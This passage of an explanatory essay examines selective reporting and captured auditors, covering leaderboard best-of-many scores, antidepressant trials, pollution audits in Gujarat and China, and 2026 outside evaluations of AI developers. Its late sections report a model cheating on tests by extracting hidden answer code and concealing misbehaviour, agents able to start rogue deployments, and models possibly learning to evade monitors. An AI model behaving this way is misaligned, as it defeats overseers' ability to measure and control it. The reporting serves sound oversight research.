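| 27 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.46 |

Suppose each version answers 400 fresh questions and would get 70% of them right in the long run. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the best of 27 versions will score around 74.6%, about two standard errors too high. A normal 95% margin of error is also about two standard errors, so the published margin would miss the true score about half the time. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, since going from one version to ten adds 1.5 standard errors, while going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of one.

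A developer that wants its model to look incapable of something dangerous would report the lowest score instead, and the same arithmetic applies in reverse. In that case an overseer may prefer the highest score, because someone who wants to misuse the model can also try 27 times.

A selected result can still be informative. Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2021 that the highest results from a larger set can be more informative than the same number of random ones. The last column of the table shows why. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can subtract two standard errors, and the corrected figure is then about twice as precise as a single run. But if the errors have a long upper tail, so that extremely high scores are fairly common, the best of 27 can be less precise than a single run. The correction requires knowing that there were 27 runs.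 A reader who takes the score for a single run is wrong by two standard errors, and one who only suspects selection doesn't know how much to subtract.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. Developers advertise high rankings, and journalists report them.

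*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the study began after they noticed that voters were shown one of Cohere's models less often than the researchers expected.

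To test how much a second attempt could raise a model's score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different labels. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also rejected the study's simulations, which put the benefit of private testing at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Those figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ from each other, and the researchers chose that amount. Arena estimates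 that the benefit is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

Arena is probably right about the size of the bonus. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions should score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. An 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52% of comparisons. The margins on the identical copies suggest a standard error of about 11 points each. If so, two copies would typically differ by 12 points, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the researchers' complaint still stands, because a developer that picks its best score is exploiting these chance differences. Four models ranked between the identical copies, so even a small bonus can lift a model several places in the days after its launch, when it gets the most attention.

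Versions also differ in real ways, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best one is good. That is true if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality and the developer releases the version that won. Meta's Llama 4 entry did not meet the second condition. In April 2025 Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the version that Meta had released for download.

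Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in force in October 2026, treats a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Arena had originally promised a preliminary label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model it hasn't fully released must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

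Developers may still withdraw an unreleased version at any time, and Arena sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap on unreleased versions, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither. The preliminary label addresses the role of chance, since fresh votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, but readers still don't learn how many other versions scored lower.

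### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Drug companies face the same temptation with clinical trials, and researchers have been able to count what went unreported. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must name the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, and later submit the raw data. The FDA therefore has a nearly complete list of trials that doesn't depend on which results were published.

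For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
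| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The 11 misleading articles all highlighted something other than the main outcome the company had named in advance, and nine left out the result for that outcome.

The drugs did work better than a placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. Turner and colleagues found a benefit of 0.31 standard deviations of patients' improvement in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The FDA's results for only the published trials give 0.37. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 exaggeration. The other 0.04 or so comes from how journals reported the trials they published, so obtaining the missing trials would not have corrected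 it.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journal editors had rejected them. Editors may well have preferred exciting findings, in which case people with no stake in the drug were partly responsible for the gap.

### How well registration has worked

Public registration is meant to give everyone the kind of list the FDA has. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a group of leading journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it in advance. In 2007 a federal law made it compulsory to register many trials and post their results.

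*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven (47%) of the 15 unsuccessful ones. For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of the unsuccessful trials, by the follow-up's slightly different count. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and to zero when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

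Of the 30 trials listed in the follow-up, 22 have a number in a public register. All 22 were published in a journal, although two unsuccessful ones appeared only in a joint article with a favourable analysis. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published. Registration may not explain the difference, since five of those six trials tested the same drug, and companies were also under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity to be more open. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role but accept that reporting might have improved without them.

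Many sponsors still break the rules on posting results. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required by law to post them. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

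A legal duty to post results seems to help even when it is poorly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of trials at seven universities had posted summary results, compared with 77% in another study of trials under federal mandates. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers one class of diabetes drugs, found that sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials under the legal duty but only 177 of the other 687. The duty may not explain the whole difference, since sponsors of the trials it covers may also have more staff for paperwork.

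The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but companies are not always the worst offenders. Among French trials that finished in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials had results in a register within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). A public hospital usually has less to gain than a company from hiding a drug's failure, so many of the missing public-sector results are probably due to neglect. Neglect wastes data, but it biases the record less than suppression does if good and bad results are equally likely to go missing.

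Registers also have gaps that sponsors can use. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the American requirement to post results doesn't cover observational studies or phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mostly check safety. Some sponsors have left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing the results, according to earlier research cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*.

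### What a register of AI evaluations would need

The record of drug trials and the leaderboard suggests at least five entries for each evaluation.

| Entry | Deadline | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The test, the version of the model and the main measure of success | Before the first run | Switching to a measure that turned out better |
| The number of versions and runs, the tools the model may use and the effort testers will make | Before the first run, with later changes dated | Presenting the best of many attempts as the only one |
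| The results that would cause concern | Before the first run | Deciding what a score means after seeing it |
| Every result, including those of abandoned tests | A fixed date, whether or not the developer says it has finished | Keeping bad results back or leaving a test "ongoing" |
| The tested version, if any, that the developer released | At release | Advertising one version's score for another |

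Much of the benefit comes from the first entry. Once readers know that a test took place, a developer with bad results can no longer pass as one that never tested, so readers can again infer something from its silence. This holds even if the results stay confidential. A developer could give a regulator the details of a bioweapons test and publish only the test's date, its general subject and the fact that it is complete.

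Deciding which tests to register is harder. A clinical trial takes months to set up, whereas a developer may run automated tests on every checkpoint, and its engineers run informal tests all day. Registering every test would make the important ones hard to find, but requiring registration only for important tests would let the developer decide which those are, perhaps after seeing the results.

One remedy is to require reporting by test rather than by run. A developer that cites a score on a test in a model report would have to list every run, including informal ones, of that test on every version of the model. It could still leave out tests it never cites, so the overseer would also need its own list of tests that every developer must register. Developers would also need to record changes in method. They have averaged the same coding test over five runs for one model and 25 for another,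 and sometimes left out some of its tasks, which makes the scores hard to compare even when nobody is hiding anything.

Readers cannot tell from a register alone whether it is complete. The FDA's list is good because a company that wants to sell a drug needs the agency's approval and must submit its plans first. ClinicalTrials.gov has weaker leverage over sponsors and more gaps. An AI register that relied on goodwill would probably resemble ClinicalTrials.gov at best.

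### Would compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results could leave the public knowing less. In a variation on the earlier example with five levels of safety, developers don't know their own level until they run a cheap test, and outsiders can't see whether they have run it.

Without a duty to disclose, a developer that hasn't tested its model cannot prove that it hasn't. Readers suspect that it hid a bad result, so they rate the model low. The developer does better to run the test, and unraveling then leads it to publish the result. If a law reliably punishes anyone who hides a result, readers can believe that a silent developer never tested, and they rate its model at the average, 3. Testing would also give the developer a 3 on average, but with a one-in-five chance of a 1. If the test costs money, or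 a bad result could bring lawsuits or delay a launch, the developer is better off not testing.

The argument relies on unraveling to produce disclosure when no law requires it. If readers are too trusting or can't tell who has tested, a voluntary system leads to selective reporting, as it did with antidepressants. The choice may then be between fewer tests with all results reported and more tests with only the flattering results reported.

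In Steven Shavell's 1994 model, the cost of learning about a product varies between sellers, so a seller may be silent because testing was too expensive, not because the results were bad. Sellers who are allowed to withhold bad results have a reason to test too much, because they still profit from good ones. Some of the testing that a disclosure duty discourages may therefore have been wasteful. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because an unsafe model can harm people who never bought it, and a test that nobody ran cannot lead to a repair.

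Requiring a company to run a test as well as disclose the results removes its option of staying ignorant. A company must run trials on a new drug to sell it in the United States, so requiring it to publish the results does little to discourage the trials needed for approval. The same combination would suit known dangers in AI, such as help with cyberattacks, for which an overseer can specify the test and notice when a developer hasn't run it.

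It suits exploratory work less well. No rule can list tests for dangers that nobody has thought of, and researchers may hesitate to look for them if every alarming result becomes public at once. Developers could report such findings to the overseer in confidence first and publish them later, but fully disclose from the start any test they use to support a public claim. Full disclosure is easier to justify for the leaderboard. If Arena published every private score, some developers would test fewer versions there and lose useful feedback, but readers don't see the scores from those private tests now.

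A testing requirement must also specify how thorough the testing has to be. A developer that must carry out "an evaluation" could stop after a few runs, before any rare danger had shown up, and publish the clean result in full.

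## Outside measurers: who picks them and who pays

One way to prevent half-hearted testing is to have an outsider do it. Third-party auditors, who work for neither the overseen party nor the overseer, already check company accounts, food and timber. But even an independent auditor can end up measuring only what the company has chosen.

### Honest readings from chosen sites

An outside firm could take the four readings in the ten-site example, where clean sites emit 30 units and the true average is 45. The average it reports would depend on who chooses the sites and whether the firm records what its instruments show.

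| Who chooses the four sites | Honest firm | Firm that writes down 30 every time |
|---|---|---|
| The company, which picks clean ones | 30 | 30 |
| The overseer, by lot | 45 on average | 30 |

The overseer therefore needs both an honest measuring firm and a random draw of sites. If the company picks the sites, replacing a dishonest firm with an honest one changes nothing, and back-checks would find no errors in either firm's readings.

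### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system normally worked. The plant chose an auditor, agreed a price and paid. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

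Plants could hire whichever auditor promised the best result, despite safeguards that were strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

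To check the reports, the economists sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at a sample of plants. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher for the auditors than for the engineers.

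The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

### Four changes at once

In 2009 the economists and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
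- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

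False passes fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to around 5. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

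The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Because the same plants received all the changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The economists had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the money without doing anything differently. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even with back-checks.

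Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants with the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the economists did not randomize it, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

### What the plants still controlled

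The new rules changed who measured, but auditors in both groups still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler less hard for the day. If an unannounced back-check found higher pollution a week later, nobody could tell from the two readings whether the auditor had lied or the plant had cleaned up for the visit. Some of the false passes may therefore have been accurate readings of an unusually clean day. That would hardly explain why so many readings were just under the limit, or why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

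Plants could also avoid the audit. In both groups, roughly 30% filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or said the rules did not apply to them, and others risked the penalty. The economists suspect that under the usual system the dirtiest plants were especially likely to stay out, which would make the reports missing not at random. Back-checks could not have corrected this because they tested only readings auditors had taken. The economists could still measure the effect on pollution because their final survey also covered plants that had filed nothing.

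### China's air monitors change hands

China made two of Gujarat's four changes, central assignment and central payment, on a much larger scale. Local environment bureaus used to run the country's roughly 1,500 national air-quality stations. The stations recorded automatically, but officials could interfere with the air that reached them, as in Xi'an, where they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. From 2016 the central government had six private companies run the stations instead. It assigned each company cities in several provinces, to make close ties with local officials less likely, and paid all the operating costs.

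However, the companies could also win business from local governments. These governments ran their own monitors, mostly in industrial zones and less urban areas, and bought equipment and services for them. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, the economists Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye examined 431 contracts that local governments signed with the six companies between 2015 and 2018.

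After the reform, local governments bought more from the company assigned to their stations, relative to the other five companies. Among city-company pairs that did business at some point, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, on a base of 12.5%. Across all pairs, including those that never did business, it rose by 1.2 points, on a base of 0.9%. Most cities never signed such a contract, but both increases were larger than their bases.

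After a city signed a contract with its assigned company, its national stations reported about 5% less fine-particle pollution, but satellite estimates for the area within ten kilometres of the stations did not change.

### Influence or cleaner air?

The three economists conclude that local officials were in effect buying favourable readings. One piece of evidence is the age of each city's party secretary, its most powerful official. A secretary's promotion depends partly on air quality and is unlikely after the age of 57. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, around which many promotions take place, and it dropped off sharply where the secretary was 58.

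The fall in reported pollution after a contract was smaller in rainy periods, which suggests that the method was spraying water around the station. Rain washes particles out of the air, so spraying achieves less when it is already raining.

After a contract, local regulators also penalised air pollution less often at factories within 15 kilometres of a station and more often at factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not shift in this way. A city that was really cleaning the air around its stations would have had little reason to penalise nearby factories less often.

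Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, accepts that the contracts increased but is less convinced that this shows manipulation. Yang had earlier helped show that Chinese cities cleaned the air near their monitors. If officials moved polluting activity from within three kilometres of a station to a few kilometres further out, the station would correctly record cleaner air, while a satellite average over a wider area would stay the same.

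This is a serious objection. The main satellite estimates are coarser than they look, because the economists interpolated them from grid cells about 50 kilometres across. They also used a much sharper satellite measure of haze, averaged over five kilometres around each station, and again found no change. This makes a large relocation less likely but does not rule out a small cleanup right beside the stations.

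The contracts may also have an innocent explanation, since a city might find it easier and cheaper to hire a company it already works with. But familiarity usually grows slowly, and the contracts increased abruptly when the reform began. Yang also asks why a company would risk its central contract for a local one worth much less.

At least one company's staff did take such a risk. People tampering with the stations in Linfen in 2018 blocked air inlets, pointed electric fans at the samplers and switched equipment off at night, which lowered the readings by 30% to 50%, according to Yang. The authorities detained 16 people, including local environment officials and company staff, and the company lost its qualification to run stations. The case proves that officials and operators colluded, but not that the company was rewarded with a local contract.

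Fisman and his co-authors estimate that, in the more polluted cities with such contracts, collusion cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit. They found that fine-particle pollution fell by 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in those cities than in comparable ones, and divided this by a benefit of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms from another study. The estimate is rough because that study measured the effect of introducing automated stations, not of changing who ran them. Yang adds that the reform may have been worthwhile even if some cities got around it, because officials who could once tamper for free now had to award a real contract.

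### When a false report pays

The two cases suggest a simple test for an outside measurer. Suppose a false report brings the measurer a gain G, such as a bribe or more work later, and costs it L if the overseer finds out. The chance of that is p. If the measurer cares only about money, lying pays when

G > p × L

Gujarat back-checked 20% of readings. If each back-check exposes any false reading it tests, an auditor's loss from being caught would have to be at least five times the gain from lying to deter a single false reading. Repeated lying is riskier, because an auditor who falsified ten readings would have only about an 11% chance of escaping every back-check.

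In China, the companies stood to lose far more than a local contract was worth. If the central contract was worth 50 times as much, collusion would be profitable only when the chance of losing the central contract was below 2%. Companies that colluded may have thought detection was that unlikely, or expected more than one contract in return.

An overseer can change the terms of the inequality in four ways:

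1. **Assignment.** If someone other than the overseen party picks the measurer, a reputation for leniency no longer wins work, so G falls.
2. **Payment.** If the fee comes from elsewhere and doesn't depend on the result, the overseen party cannot reward or punish the measurer through it.
3. **Future business.** The overseen party must not be able to offer other contracts or jobs instead. China met the first two conditions but not this one. A ban on such contracts would help, although it might discourage companies from bidding to run the stations.
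4. **Back-checks.** Repeat measurements raise p, provided that the people who make them are independent too. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

The inequality does not cover the fifth condition, control of scope. A measurer with nothing to gain from lying will still produce a misleading average if the overseen party picks the sites, knows the date or can decline to take part. The measurer or the overseer therefore has to make those decisions, working from a complete list of what there is to measure. China's central government had largely done this by choosing most of the station sites itself, but Gujarat's plants still got advance notice and could avoid filing.

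These conditions cost money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform had a full cost of $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and benefits of $7,300 per plant. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI developer justifies. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on the company's own statements. At level 2, they spend months examining internal records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. At level 3, the audit lasts several years and auditors have authority to look at anything. At level 4, continuous checks should catch even a company determined to deceive its auditors, reliably enough to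 support a treaty between rival states.

The proposal recommends level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 with enough investment.

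The table compares what they specify for each level with the five conditions.

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not pick the auditor | Not required | Not required | Not required | Independently selected teams |
| The company does not pay | Not required | Not required | Required | Not stated separately |
| Limits on other ties | Disclosure of conflicts | Waiting periods for staff changing sides, income from a range of clients | Stricter financial disclosure | Not stated separately |
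| Someone checks the auditor's work | Not required | Accreditation | An oversight body can inspect the audit | Several teams verify independently |
| The auditor controls the scope | Mostly limited to one system | Wider, but based on samples | Any system, process or decision | All relevant systems, with unannounced inspections |

At levels 1 and 2, the only ones recommended for now, a company can still choose and pay its auditor. Some of the proposal's general principles would reduce the resulting pressure: payment should not depend on the findings, audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and standard contracts should make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Separating auditing from consulting addresses the weakness that Chinese cities apparently exploited.

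Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the company, and call for progress by the end of 2026. They suggest that insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund only in combination with assignment and back-checks.

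Auditors at level 2 have less control over scope than the length of the audit suggests. They assume that the areas they sample represent the rest. As in the ten-site example, this is safe only if the company did not choose the sample. Otherwise, an honest audit lasting months could approve the company's main product and miss a riskier model that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".

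They also say auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen an inquiry as it proceeds. For the highest levels, they propose sampling records at random and tracking how the company uses its computing power, which could reveal models missing from its list. Random sampling is not technically difficult, unlike tracking computing power, so it could start at level 2. The auditor would still depend on the company for a complete set of records to sample from.

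Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms did much the same job in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, and their organisations specialise in different risks. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, so that auditors don't have to start again every year.

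The small number of developers also makes it hard to limit future business. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An AI auditor with five clients must get at least 20% of its income from the largest. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to the next model, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have to agree terms with the developers they assess. Continued access is part of G, so having someone else pay does not remove the incentive to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning evaluators for several years at a time and requiring developers to give them access.

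## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 the leading AI developers began showing outside evaluators models and records that outsiders had rarely seen. Their agreements with evaluators differ in who decides what the evaluator sees and who decides how much of it the public sees.

What an outside evaluator may measure and what it may publish are separate decisions. In the ten-site example, an honest evaluator who sees only four clean sites picked by the company reports an average of 30. If the evaluator can measure all ten sites but may publish only the four readings the company picks, the public sees the same 30, but the evaluator knows that the true average is 45. Some agreements allow the evaluator to warn readers that the missing readings would change the conclusion. Others forbid this, which leaves the public no better off than if nobody had measured the other six sites.

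### A right to leave quietly

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about what its agents could do and how it monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

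METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then chose what non-public information METR could release. METR wrote the joint public report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

Until a company had approved the release of any information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, without an announcement. Readers know that the four named companies stayed, but not whether another joined and left. Suppose that 100 companies take part in such assessments, 20 have alarming results, and half of those 20 leave. Ten of the remaining 90 have alarming results, so the published rate is 11% instead of 20%. A company can also benefit without leaving, because an evaluator who knows that it could leave has a reason to keep it happy.

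METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including the offer of a silent exit. It contested relatively few redactions and mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

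All these choices favour the companies, although most editors would cut a claim that is both weak and marginal. The comparisons could have helped a regulator decide which company to inspect first.

### A report that needed approval

In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. OpenAI provided the model, its raw chain of thought and updated answers to questions from the earlier pilot.

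The account still contained unwelcome results. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Cheating made this measure almost meaningless. It came to about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

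METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's evaluation only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Readers had to trust OpenAI not to use that right, and METR warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

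OpenAI also chose what to tell METR about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and had shared those incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. How well that reasoning holds depends on which incidents OpenAI shared. METR added that a future model that appeared better behaved might have learned to evade the company's monitors. Outsiders could not rule this out in an ordinary pre-release test, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

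### Access like an employee's

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. The arrangements that followed at the two companies differ considerably.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, but it kept the right to require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

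OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators, each with a specific subject. Apollo Research is examining whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training.

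The table compares six of the year's agreements.

| Agreement | Subject | Period in 2026 | The company's control over access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies | Rogue deployments | 16 February to 16 March | Could leave without any announcement | Could redact its own non-public information but not veto the report |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | One model's abilities | June | Chose which incidents and documents to share | Had to approve the account |
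| METR's assessment of Anthropic | How much AI speeds up AI research | 12 August to 29 October | Could decline individual requests | Could redact any non-public information, though METR could say so |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Risks | From October | Grants access close to that of its own risk team | Can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert action by models | Four months, announced in November | Selects models and pre-approves staff contacts | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
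| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request | Can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Money is not the companies' main source of influence in these agreements. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses "significant free tokens" (the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model). Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI is covering its computing costs.

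Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The assessment may be useful safety work, but it is not a full outside check.

### Who chooses within the pilots

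Of OpenAI's agreements, METR's probably has the best-designed limit on scope. It covers a training run that OpenAI defined by size, which leaves less room for picking a flattering case than a promise of "selected" models would. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine checkpoints, training records and reports from the company's monitors. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the run is its largest.

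Evaluators can also learn a lot by talking to employees, who often know which documents to ask for. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to speak to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

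Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that one of the company's monitors was off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement is easier to hold a company to. But engineers may say less if they expect their employer to hear what they said.

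OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot as a first step and says a more complete assessment should follow in early 2027. It also says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

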